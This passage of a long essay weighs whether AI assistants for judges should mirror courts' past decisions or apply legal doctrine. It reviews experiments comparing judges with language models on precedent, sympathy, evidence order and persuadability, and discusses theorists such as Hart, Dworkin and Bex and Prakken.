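The 31 judges are a small sample, and a larger study found a much weaker effect of sympathy. *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) reports on 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The 29 Americans came from the original experiment. For the judges outside the United States, the researchers added a third precedent, a disguised version of the tribunal's real decision on the same facts, which had reversed the conviction.

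| Change to the case | Convictions upheld | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Weak precedent for the defence instead of one for the conviction | 5 points lower | 0.19 |
| Strong precedent for the defence instead of one for the conviction | 6 points lower | 0.16 |
| Sympathetic defendant instead of unsympathetic | 9 points lower | 0.06 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the change made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, so neither precedent nor sympathy had a firmly established effect. The data also can't show which effect was stronger. The researchers divided the effect of precedent by the effect of sympathy, both measured as odds ratios, and the 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio ran from 0.3 to 2.6. They concluded that precedent had at most a modestly larger influence than sympathy.

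If the American gap was 45 points and the overall gap was nine, the gap among the other 270 judges was about five. The American judges may have been more susceptible to sympathy, or the first experiment may have overstated the effect, as small experiments with striking results often do. An assistant tuned to copy the 31 American judges could give sympathy far more weight than most judges do.

The clearest effect was on sentencing. The instructions explained the task with an example of 10, 25 or 40 years in prison, chosen at random, and judges who saw a longer example tended to impose longer sentences. The rank correlation was only 0.16, but its p-value was below 0.01.

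These results don't show that judges ignore precedent in general. *Judges in the Lab* (2021), the published version of the study, describes the precedents as horizontal, meaning that they came from the same court that was hearing the appeal. Lower courts do follow clear rulings from higher courts. Spamann and colleagues point out that every US court has respected the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, including courts that had previously ruled the other way. They think precedent has the least influence when no earlier case is directly on point, and those are the cases in which a judge has the most reason to ask an assistant for help.

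### The appeal before GPT-4o

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the original appeal, with the same two defendants and the same two precedents. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. These results were the reverse of the judges' and similar to the students'.

The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would decide and told it to consider sympathy, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and the researchers lightly edited. The first version of their paper reports little success with such prompts, and the revised version reports none.

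GPT-4o may have had an advantage in this task. Both the tribunal's decisions and the 2016 experiment were public long before the model's training ended, so its training data may have included the finding that federal judges favoured the sympathetic defendant. If so, its predictions of the judges' decisions did not reflect that finding.

Posner and Saran describe the model as following the law more accurately than the judges. That description is debatable in this case because the precedent supporting the defence was weak. The earlier court had not needed its definition to reach its decision, so a careful lawyer could treat the definition as *obiter dicta*. The experiment did not test whether GPT-4o could distinguish *obiter dicta* from a holding. It shows that the model responded to the precedent's content, which is only part of applying precedent correctly.

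The experiment also used only one appeal. Running a model on the same appeal hundreds of times gives a precise estimate of how it decides that appeal, but doesn't show how it would decide a different one.

### A car accident under a rule and a standard

A second experiment used a more ordinary dispute, in which a passenger was hurt in a car accident while getting a lift from a friend. The judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim (a choice-of-law question). Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given the case to 61 US federal judges, and Posner and Saran gave it to GPT-5 and other models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026).

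Some participants had to decide as a Wyoming judge and others as a South Dakota judge. Wyoming's rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota's standard applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which requires the judge to weigh several connections. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* lists the two other features that varied: the place of the accident and how sympathetic the parties were.

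In choosing between two states' laws, GPT-5 followed the doctrine in every case, and the judges followed it 52 percent of the time. Choosing at random would match the doctrine about half the time. The sample of 61 judges is too small to show that they did no better than chance, since their result is compatible with a true rate of about 40 to 65 percent. The judges followed the doctrine somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

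Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed the doctrine every time, under both the rule and the standard. Some of the other models did not, so not all language models are this strictly formalist. Posner and Saran suggest that models become more formalist as they improve.

The researchers follow Klerman and Spamann in counting any departure from the doctrine as an error, but they acknowledge that under a standard a departure may be a legitimate use of discretion. "Error" fits the Wyoming cases better, because the rule there leaves judges nothing to weigh. In South Dakota, a judge could reasonably give more weight to one connection than the researchers did, so GPT-5's perfect score there means that it always weighed the connections as they expected.

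The judges also occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, according to the University of Chicago Law School's account of Posner's lecture. Random errors would mostly cancel out in a large archive, but if many judges misread a provision in the same way, an assistant trained on their decisions would learn the misreading.

### Instructions to follow the law or do justice

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments on how models trade off a legal rule against a just result, which neither of the experiments above tested directly. The experiments used vignettes, or short descriptions of invented cases, to compare GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. They produced about 50,000 decisions.

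The human participants balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When prompted to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave. When prompted to decide on the basis of justice, they disregarded the legal rules.

A simple formula, which is not Katz and Zamir's own, shows the difference. Suppose a decision depends on two considerations:

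score = a × law + b × justice

Law is +1 if the rule favours the applicant and −1 if it does not. Justice ranges from −1 to +1, with positive values favouring the applicant. The applicant wins if the score is above zero. In a hypothetical court whose thirty-day limit for appeals has no exceptions, law is −1 for everyone who files late. One late applicant was busy at work, which rates 0.3 for justice, and another was in a coma, which rates 0.9.

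| Decision-maker | a | b | Busy at work | In a coma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who balances | 2 | 3 | −1.1, refused | +0.7, admitted |
| Model told to follow the law | 2 | 0 | −2.0, refused | −2.0, refused |
| Model told to do justice | 0 | 3 | +0.9, admitted | +2.7, admitted |

The judge treats the two applicants differently because the rule carries weight but a strong enough case can outweigh it. Each model treats them the same because the instruction, in effect, makes it give almost no weight to one of the two considerations, the rule or the strength of the case.

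Katz and Zamir tried several ways of changing this. Making the models give reasons or supplying them with precedents had little effect on their decisions, although both affected the human participants. The models became somewhat less formalist when prompts told them either to consider sympathy for a party or to predict what judges would decide instead of deciding the case themselves, but they remained far more rigid than people.

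The result for precedents contrasts with the war crimes appeal, in which GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and the judges hardly responded at all. The experiments differ in so many ways that the contrast has no single explanation, but it is still a reason not to treat either result as a fixed trait of models or of judges.

A related experiment suggests that GPT-4o can favor the rules even on moral questions. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, a page on Katz's research, describes a study of contracts in which one party falls into hardship. People sometimes waived their rights or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right. Developers can't assume that a model will consider hardship whenever the prompt allows it.

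### Building a mirroring assistant with a prompt

The cheapest way to make a mirroring assistant is to prompt a general-purpose language model to predict what a judge would decide. Katz and Zamir's prediction prompt essentially does this, and their results suggest that the assistant's advice would be closer to doctrine than judges' decisions are. A court that bought it as a guide to its own practice would get something closer to an assistant that applies doctrine.

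Mixing the two instructions would not solve the problem. Suppose 100 applicants miss the strict thirty-day limit, and judges admit the 30 with the most serious reasons. A model told to follow the law refuses all 100 and agrees with the judges in 70 cases. To match the judges' 30 percent, a builder might tell the model to do justice in a random 30 cases and to follow the law in the rest. If the model admits everyone in the first group, it will admit, on average, nine applicants the judges admitted and 21 they refused. The overall rate then matches the judges' rate, but agreement on individual cases falls from 70 to 58.

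A better prompt could describe which circumstances influence judges and by how much. Someone would first have to find this out from an archive or from experiments, which is most of the work of predicting outcomes. The prompt would also have to state explicitly that judges favour, say, remorseful defendants, whereas a model trained on outcomes can learn this without anyone writing it down.

Posner's lecture offers an explanation for why prediction prompts fall short. According to the University of Chicago Law School's report, Posner said that AI learns the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, without access to the motives and institutional pressures behind decisions. In the first war crimes experiment, for example, the reasons judges gave left out the factor that best explained their votes. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because models are also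 trained on the work of legal realists and on research into judges' biases, which describe some of what opinions leave out.

The models' consistency can also hide disagreement among judges. Katz and Zamir found far less variation, or noise, in the models' decisions than in people's. Suppose 60 percent of judges would admit a certain late appeal and the rest would refuse it. A perfectly consistent model that predicts the majority view will always advise admitting it. That advice is as accurate as any single answer can be, but it doesn't show that judges are divided. An assistant could report the 60 percent instead, but only if it had a sound estimate of the split. Asking a consistent model the same question many times won't provide that estimate.

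These findings also matter for assistants that apply doctrine, because doctrine often includes fairness, as the three-factor test for late appeals does. A model that takes "follow the law" to mean "leave justice out" could misapply the many provisions that require a judge to consider hardship. The GPT-5 results under South Dakota's standard are mildly reassuring, but that standard is based on connections to a state, not fairness.

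These findings have two limits. First, a vignette gives a judge a few paragraphs and no real parties, whereas Spamann and Klöhn's judges had full briefs and most of an hour. Spamann and colleagues argue that hearing both sides, having time to reflect and having to give reasons may change how judges decide, so vignettes may not accurately show the human pattern that a mirroring assistant is supposed to copy. Second, newer models have overtaken the three tested. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had perfect scores on the accident case, which gives no sign that formalism is fading, but the researchers did not ask them to balance a rule against justice.

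### Prestige, victims and the order of evidence

A model that follows the law despite one kind of sympathy may still be swayed by other legally irrelevant factors. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models on invented cases in which one irrelevant detail changed. The models were two versions of ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

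The largest effect appeared in an employment discrimination case, where every model awarded the employees more when the employer was a prestigious company rather than an ordinary one. ChatGPT 5 Thinking raised the average award from $13.9 million to $21.8 million, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from $24.3 million to $74.5 million. In earlier research, people awarded about three times as much against prestigious companies, an effect only Gemini matched. Prestige is not a legal ground for higher damages, but the models may have treated it as a sign of higher pay, which would mean the employees had lost more.

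Victims also received higher character ratings from the models. The models rated a student as more moral and trustworthy if a classmate broke an iPad borrowed from her than if the classmate returned it intact. The increase ranged from 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.5 for people. An expert witness's university made less difference to the models than to people. The effect of a defendant's occupation varied by model. DeepSeek sentenced a doctor who stole from patients to 3.14 years and a receptionist to 2.08, while the other models that answered treated the two about equally.

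Liu ran each prompt only ten times per model, and the answers varied widely. Gemini's awards against the same kind of company ranged from $20 million to $325 million, so a few extreme answers could change an average substantially. The human figures come from separate studies with different materials, and they do not describe judges. The study is better evidence that models can respond to irrelevant details than of how they compare with courts in this respect.

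*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people more closely. It used six simplified criminal cases from Poland, each with one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, and changed only the order of the two passages. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 in 720 trials each. The human ratings came from an earlier study of Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople. In roughly half of the trials, participants also rated guilt after the first passage.

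| Average final rating of guilt | Incriminating passage first | Incriminating passage last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, two ratings | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Both people and models gave more weight to whatever came last. GPT-4o was at least as susceptible to this effect as the people were, although it had ignored the defendant's character in the war crimes appeal. GPT-5.2 was much less susceptible. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the effect by about 0.3 points, but no prompt removed it.

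An assistant with this weakness would mirror a human failing by accident, but that would not make it a good mirror of people, because its errors may differ from theirs in other ways. When asked for an interim rating, GPT-4o gave higher final ratings in both orders, whereas people's final ratings moved further in the direction of the passage they had read last.

### Models as judges between two advocates

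A court hears both sides, so an assistant's advice may also depend on how well each side argues. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case, which Suttle and Lillis took as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer.

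Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for each side. In every trial, a model acting as judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side from different advocates. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judge that paid no attention to the quality of the arguments would let each advocate win about half the time. They measured departures from this as

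persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is (75 − 25) ÷ 200 = 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when the same advocate always wins.

All 20 judge set-ups were persuadable to a statistically significant degree. The stronger advocate in a pair won 58 to 71 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the advocates saw only the facts and the legal question, the stronger advocate in each judge's most uneven pairing won 67 percent of the time before Gemini 3 Pro, 72 percent before GPT-5.1 and 73 percent before Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with its larger reasoning allowance. Before DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, the stronger advocate won 90 percent of the time.

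This is consistent with the perfect scores on the accident case. A rule about where an accident happened leaves advocates little to argue over, whereas these appeals had divided experienced judges. A model can be strictly formalist where the doctrine is clear and still depend heavily on the advocates where it is not.

A judge should respond to better arguments, so some persuadability is desirable, but models may respond to presentation instead. To test this, the researchers gave the advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed good points, the summary should have narrowed the gap. Average persuadability across the six set-ups of the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI barely changed, from 0.113 to 0.109. This suggests that presentation influenced the models, although a strong advocate may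 also develop the same point more fully.

A low persuadability score isn't necessarily a good sign either. The least persuadable set-up was GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, a small model that may have been unable to tell strong arguments from weak ones. Suttle (2026) writes in *Judge Dread?*, an article for Irish lawyers, that nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable, because no one has run the experiment on them. Builders of a mirroring assistant therefore have no human figure to aim for yet.

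The choice of model can matter more than any of these influences. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five leading systems whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal if the other party would be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, a Gemini Pro model 71.3 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent of the time. The question was what to advise a contracting party, not how a court should rule, but the answers varied too much to generalise safely from one model to "AI judges". The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025, so a court choosing an assistant a year later would need to repeat the tests on its intended model.

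## The arguments for mirroring courts and for applying doctrine

Experiments can show that judges and language models respond to different features of a case, but they can't settle which response an assistant should copy, because that depends on what courts owe the people whose cases they decide.

### Equality and planning

One common argument for mirroring is that courts should treat like cases alike. No judge can read thousands of her colleagues' decisions, but a model trained on them can show how they have treated cases like hers, so she should see its forecast before she decides. Floris Bex and Henry Prakken examine this argument in several papers. One of them, *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, 2021), quotes an ambitious version by Babic, Chen and colleagues, in which a system trained on past behaviour forecasts what its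 user would decide "absent lapses in rationality".

*Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* replies that consistency has two meanings. It can mean that different judges would decide the same case the same way. Courts could guarantee this by making every judge obey one algorithm, but that consistency would be worth little if the algorithm were wrong. Consistency can also mean that judges decide similar cases similarly, but an algorithm may sort cases by features unrelated to legal similarity.

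*The legal prediction industry* (Bex and Prakken, 2020) gives an example of how this happens. A criminal judge may properly consider whether a defendant would lose his job if sent to prison. Unemployment correlates with where people live, so a model may learn to use addresses instead. But no judge could tell a defendant that he must go to prison because he lives in the Bronx, while his accomplice from the Upper East Side gets a conditional sentence.

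In the second archive of late appeals, judges excused 90 percent of documented applicants who had lawyers and 40 percent of those who did not. A mirroring assistant would therefore treat two applicants with the same hospital certificate differently if only one had a lawyer. But there is also an equality argument for mirroring. A judge who admits the applicant from the hospital treats that person better than the 150 documented applicants without lawyers whom her colleagues refused. A court that wants to close the gap must accept some inequality between earlier and later applicants.

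A second argument for mirroring is that the more closely judges keep to their past practice, the better people can plan. People need to know the legal consequences of an act before they commit themselves, and those consequences are whatever the courts will impose. Holmes's bad man reasons this way, and so does Benjamin Alarie, a tax law professor in Toronto who co-founded a company that predicts tax rulings. In a 2016 article, Alarie argued that more data and better methods of inference would eventually remove most legal uncertainty, which he called the "legal singularity". Parties might still dispute what happened, but rarely the legal consequences of agreed facts. A business could find out before hiring someone whether a court would classify that person as an employee or a contractor. *Can AI Make Justice More Just?*, Alarie's interview with Tews (2026), also covers how AI could make the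 legal system more accessible.

This is a good case for giving forecasts to the public but a weaker one for giving them to judges, because the business can use its forecast whether or not the judge sees one. Bex and Prakken, who oppose such tools on the bench, accept them for litigants, since a company that is often in court gains money if the forecasts are even slightly better than its own employees' guesses. To show that judges should keep to a practice, Alarie's supporters would need evidence that people have relied on it. Such reliance is plausible in tax and contracts, but not when someone is unexpectedly in hospital on the thirtieth day after a judgment.

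### The wisdom of departures

Posner and Saran defend judges' departures from rules, which formalists call errors. In a passage that Norton and Rapoport (2025) quote in *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, they write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results. They also argue that, since GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal much as law students did, it must be a worse judge than professionals are, unless students judge better than professionals do. If departures reflect experience, a model trained on case outcomes could help less experienced judges benefit from that experience.

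The argument from expertise is incomplete, because experienced judges may run hearings and weigh testimony far better than any student and still be wrong to let a defendant's likeability affect whether they find that he committed a crime. Jason Willick, a columnist whose article is excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, thought the result showed either the judges' "manifest fallibility" or "their superior wisdom", and perhaps both. The experiment can't settle this, because it measured whether judges departed from doctrine, not whether anyone was better off.

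In a bracketed note to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Posner and Saran doubt that there are many cases in which strict application of rules is desirable. But they use this point to defend human judges, not machines that copy them. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

Outcomes may also be a poor record of judges' wisdom. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, told Rapoport that if the law and the evidence compel her to set a bad precedent, she will "hold my nose and do it". She then tries to limit the damage, for example by ruling orally instead of publishing an opinion, explaining in a footnote that she dislikes the result, or urging the appeal court to reconsider its approach. She also warns lawyers early that they may regret asking for a ruling, and suggests that they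 settle. A model trained on outcomes would learn nothing from a case that settled after such a warning, because the judge never decided it.

### Who may correct the courts

Another argument for mirroring is that software designers have no authority to change the law or correct the courts. Those powers belong to legislatures and higher courts. A designer whose assistant moves thousands of rulings away from existing practice, towards the designer's own reading of doctrine, has changed how the law operates. The designer should therefore copy the courts and leave any correction to them. Pruss and Allen's concern about who writes a judge's prompt also supports this argument. Paar (2026) goes further, arguing that legal systems would have to radically rethink the judiciary's role in a democracy to accommodate machines that replace judges.

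But copying a court takes choices too. *AI and The Ordinance of Reason* describes the choices behind a model that mirrors the US Supreme Court. It concedes that one could easily argue that the Court should not consider some of the things the model's builders wrote into the code, which they could amend. The builders also had to choose the model's size. A larger model would match the cases it had learned from more closely but might do worse on new ones, so they looked for "a middle ground".

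The designer of a mirroring assistant for late appeals would have to decide which judges and years to include, and whether to give the model information about whether an applicant has a lawyer. Including that information is also a decision. The argument from authority is therefore a better reason for courts to control and publish an assistant's specification than for preferring one design over the other.

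### What a court owes the parties

The argument for applying doctrine begins with a court's duty to decide each party's own case under law that anyone could have read beforehand. A forecast can't meet that duty because it rests on how a group of other people fared. Bex and Prakken connect this to the writer Cathy O'Neil's criticism of "bucketing", as when a bank refuses someone a loan because people in the same statistical group often default.

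Bex and Prakken also report a difficult question from their colleague Giovanni Sartor: what if judges who always followed an algorithm made 10 mistakes in 100 cases, while judges who studied every case made 15? Someone who did not yet know the details of her own case would have good reason to prefer the algorithm. Bex and Prakken concede that if a legal system aims to make as few errors as possible in the long run, they see no principled reason to reject such a tool. They think that most legal procedures aim at justice in the case at hand, and that choosing between these aims is a matter of policy.

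The practical obstacles are large. The benefit might disappear if judges treated the forecast as one consideration among many, which is how they would use an assistant. Someone would also have to count the mistakes, and past outcomes can't be the standard because some of them are mistakes.

### Correlations and reasons

A further argument for doctrine is that a judge can't give a past frequency as a reason for a decision. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi (2024) imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts every judgment word for word from statistical patterns in earlier texts. It rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, exactly as a human judge would have done. When Tom asks why, the monster's true answer is that certain patterns of characters tend to follow others, which isn't even an attempt to justify the order. Afrouzi argues that a legal decision must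 rest on reasons that are at least meant to justify it, and that data-driven AI rests its outputs on correlations. Afrouzi therefore concludes that such a system can't give valid legal decisions, even if every outcome is right.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh holds that an AI judge need only give persuasive reasons for its ruling, whether or not those reasons produced it. Afrouzi replies that someone could write a good justification for a ruling based on the positions of the planets, and Tom would still be entitled to ignore it. In many disputes, no single answer is right before the court decides, and the court's answer gets its authority partly from how the court reached it. The court therefore has to decide on the basis of reasons.

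Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, doubts that human judges meet this standard. Cox's objection applies even to judges who know their reasons and have good ones, unlike the usual complaint that judges hide bad motives or don't know their own minds. Such a judge may be unsure what she ought to do, and if she responds rationally to that doubt, she will often write an opinion that leaves out part of what moved her. If a litigant has a right to an explanation that matches the actual basis of the decision, that right gives no reason to prefer a human judge.

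Afrouzi's argument concerns machines that replace judges, and it applies equally to a language model that recites doctrine and one that forecasts outcomes. It distinguishes the two designs only when a human judge makes the decision. A doctrine-applying assistant might list three points for her: the delay was short, the reason was good and the other side was unharmed. She can check each point against the papers and adopt it as her own reason, however the software arrived at it. If a mirroring assistant shows her only that colleagues refused 60 percent of similar applicants, she has nothing she can give as a reason in the judgment.

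### Error in the record

Defenders of applying doctrine also argue that court decisions contain mistakes and prejudice, that an AI faithfully mirroring them will reproduce both, and that judges shouldn't take advice from such a system. The experiments with judges support the first claim, at least in showing that some legally irrelevant factors affect decisions.

Bex and Prakken reject a comparison with medicine that is commonly used to argue that the tool need only be better than people. Doctors may have to consult software that recognises skin cancer better than they do, but the doctor's and the software's answers are both about whether the patient has cancer, and a microscope can show which is right. An outcome predictor is more like software that predicts what a doctor without a microscope would say. That software would be counted as correct if it predicted that the doctor would miss a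 tumour and the doctor did.

Builders could remove the worst decisions from the training data. To identify them, they would need a standard other than practice, and the obvious one is doctrine. Supporters of mirroring can fairly answer that doctrine has faults too, since a statute can be unjust and judges may be quietly softening it in practice.

There is some evidence that rule-based software can reduce error. Prakken (2024), in *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*, cites a 1991 Dutch study of Tessec, a system for officials who decided benefit claims. Errors appeared in 34 of 50 cases before Tessec was introduced and in 18 of 50 afterwards. This was a simple before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the office may explain part of the improvement. Benefit rules also leave less to judgment than most questions that reach a court.

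### Legislatures and the textualist case

In a democracy, the elected legislature changes the law by changing its text. A mirroring assistant would lag behind each amendment, so judges should have one that works from the text. One reply is that a legislature may well want the courts' practice to continue if it has watched them apply a provision for years and then re-enacts it unchanged. That reply holds for interpretations that courts have announced, but it is much weaker for an unspoken pattern, such as favouring applicants with lawyers, which the legislature may never have noticed.

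*Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2025) takes the argument from text to its extreme by imagining a new democracy in 2030, where people write the statutes and a state-run language model called Judge.AI applies them. A citizen can describe a planned act and learn whether it is legal, and the model will give the same answer if the state later prosecutes. There is no case law, and there are no judges or lawyers. Kieffaber argues that textualists have to welcome this system because predictability is the one aim their theory ultimately serves, and Judge.AI provides more of it than any existing system. If they object that the results might be unjust, Kieffaber argues, they are making a moral argument, which their own theory forbids.

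Kieffaber also distinguishes predictability from mere continuity. A despot who always rules in his own interest is easy to forecast, but he can change course on a whim, while written words stay the same. If that is right, a court's regular habits don't provide the kind of predictability people should be able to count on, and Alarie's argument is somewhat weaker.

But predictability alone does not favour text over practice. If the state built a second machine that copied how courts had decided before the change, and let citizens question it in advance, they could plan around its answers just as safely. Only the text offers control, because legislators can foresee what their words will do and voters can replace the legislators. Kieffaber mentions the legislators' foresight but denies that democracy has value apart from predictability, because a majority can enact anything, good or bad. Someone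 who values the voters' control for its own sake has a better reason to want an assistant that applies doctrine, and can want one without wanting Judge.AI.

The thought experiment also assumes that the machine interprets words with perfect accuracy. This sets aside open texture, and therefore the cases in which textualists disagree with each other.

### The judge's own question

Some of these disagreements come from overlooking whether a lawyer or a judge is asking. A lawyer whose client filed late wants to know what the court will do. If similar applicants succeed 40 percent of the time, the lawyer can use that number to advise whether the application is worth paying for. The judge who hears the application can't use the number as a prediction, because she would be predicting her own decision, which was Hart's objection to the prediction theory.

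Hart's distinction between two points of view on rules, from *The Concept of Law* (1961), explains the difference. Someone who takes the external point of view observes regularities in people's behaviour and predicts that they will continue. Someone who takes the internal point of view treats the rule as a standard, using it to guide her own conduct and to criticise others who break it. A commentary published by the Mises Institute recounts Hart's example of a traffic light, which an observer takes as a sign that drivers will probably stop when it is red, and a driver takes as a signal to stop. A driver who merely estimated the chance that she would brake would have misunderstood her position, and so would a judge who merely forecast her own ruling.

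The natural reply is that a mirroring assistant forecasts her colleagues' decisions, not hers. If most competent judges would refuse an application, that is some evidence that refusing it is correct. US federal judges already try to predict how a state's highest court would rule when they have to apply that state's law on a point the court has not settled. But they do so by reading statutes and precedents, so they are applying doctrine to make the prediction.

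Bex and Prakken answer the reply with an argument about probability. A tool's test results give a frequency, such as how often courts refused an application when the tool predicted refusal. The judge wants to know about one case, and she always knows more about it than the tool's prediction. In Prakken's example, 98 percent of Italians eat pasta every week and Claudia is Italian. Anyone who also knows that Claudia is allergic to pasta should not put her chance of eating it at 98 percent. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, because the same individual belongs to many groups with different frequencies.

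Suppose a tool forecasts the outcomes of 1,000 late appeals and gets all 700 clear cases right but only 100 of the 300 hard ones. Its accuracy is 80 percent overall but 33 percent in hard cases. The judge can find out whether a case is clear or hard only by studying it. Bex and Prakken conclude that once she has done that, she can ignore the forecast.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Her extra knowledge makes it wrong to adopt the 80 percent, but it doesn't make the forecast worthless. She can combine the two with Bayes' rule:

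odds of refusal after the forecast = odds before × r

Here r is the probability that the tool predicts refusal when colleagues would refuse, divided by the probability that it predicts refusal when they would admit. Suppose that, after reading the papers, she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a typical colleague would refuse, and the tool then predicts refusal. If the tool is right 80 percent of the time in cases like this, whether colleagues would refuse or admit, r is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and the chance of refusal rises to 63 percent. If this is one of the hard cases, in which the tool is right only a third of the time, r is 0.5 and the chance falls to 18 percent. The same forecast should raise her estimate in one kind of case and lower it in the other, so it is useful only if she knows how often the tool is right in cases of this kind. Bex and Prakken doubt that courts have enough cases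 to measure this, and point out that sorting cases into kinds already takes legal knowledge.

A forecast could still serve as a warning. If a judge means to admit the appeal and learns that her colleagues would probably refuse it, she has a reason to look again. She may have missed a fact or given the delay too little weight. Or her colleagues may be reacting to the missing lawyer, and she can't tell which from the forecast alone.

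An explanation in legal terms would help a judge assess a prediction. Kevin Ashley and colleagues built predictors for US trade secrets cases that work from legally relevant factors. These systems were right in up to 92 percent of cases, although people had to identify the factors by hand in much of this work. One might predict that the plaintiff will win because plaintiffs won two earlier cases in which the secret gave a competitive advantage, even though others could have worked it out from the product. A judge can read the two cases and decide whether they support the result. Bex and Prakken think that only this explanation should matter to her, and that she should disregard the tool's accuracy.

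Warnings can also pressure judges to follow the algorithm. Prakken quotes a Dutch judge who said in 2018 that judges would soon have to explain why they deviated from an algorithm's prediction, and that those who deviated too often would "have a problem". A court could reduce this pressure by showing a judge the forecast only after she has recorded a provisional decision, and by not counting how often she disagrees with it.

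The consistency check works better on a whole court than on a single case. Bex and Prakken support using predictors in research, for example to find out whether some courts are stricter than others in comparable cases. A model of the second archive would show the court the gap between applicants with and without lawyers, and the judges could then discuss whether there was a good reason for it.

### Dworkin's middle position

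In *Law's Empire* (1986), Ronald Dworkin compared a judge to a novelist writing the next chapter of a book that others began. The new chapter must fit what came before, and it should make the whole book as good as it can be. Likewise, a legal interpretation must fit existing law by accounting for enough of its statutes and decisions. If several interpretations fit, the judge should choose the one that best justifies the law as a matter of political morality. Dworkin rejected both the view that judges should repeat past decisions and the view that they may ignore them for the sake of a better result. His ideal judge, Hercules, has unlimited skill and time to interpret the entire legal system in this way.

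An assistant built on this theory would propose several principles, test how well each fits the record, discard those that fit too poorly, and rank the rest by how well they justify the record. Here is how four principles would fare on the second archive if fit were the number of decisions a principle matches.

| Principle: excuse a late appeal if the applicant has | Decisions matched, of 1,000 |
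|---|---|
| A lawyer and documents | 700 |
| A lawyer | 680 |
| Documents | 650 |
| Neither a lawyer nor documents | 370 |

The last principle fits the past decisions too poorly. A mirroring assistant would favour the first, which matches the most decisions. Dworkin's assistant would accept that the top three all fit tolerably well. It would choose the third as the one a court could defend, because documents help to prove the reason for a delay and a lawyer's presence does not. Judges' refusals of the 150 applicants who had documents but no lawyer would count as mistakes. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin allowed a judge to treat some past decisions this way. Such decisions still bind the parties, but they no longer give judges a reason to decide later cases the same way.

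Counting outcomes is a crude way to measure fit. Dworkin's judge also needs an interpretation that fits the statute, which lists three factors and doesn't mention lawyers, and the principles courts have relied on in their opinions. A more serious problem is that someone has to set the threshold for fit and supply the political morality. If the threshold is very high, the assistant just mirrors the courts, and if it is very low, the assistant can dismiss almost any practice it ranks as unjust. The objection about designers' power is stronger here than before because the designer's moral views now directly affect the advice.

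Engineers usually have to fix a machine's objective in advance, and Cox argues that this is dangerous when people are unsure what the objective should be. Cox's earlier article, *The Uncertain Judge* (Cox, 2023), describes a judge who knows all the facts, laws and theories of adjudication but is still unsure which theory is right. Cox argues that the judge should not always follow the theory most likely to be right, partly because doing so ignores the stakes.

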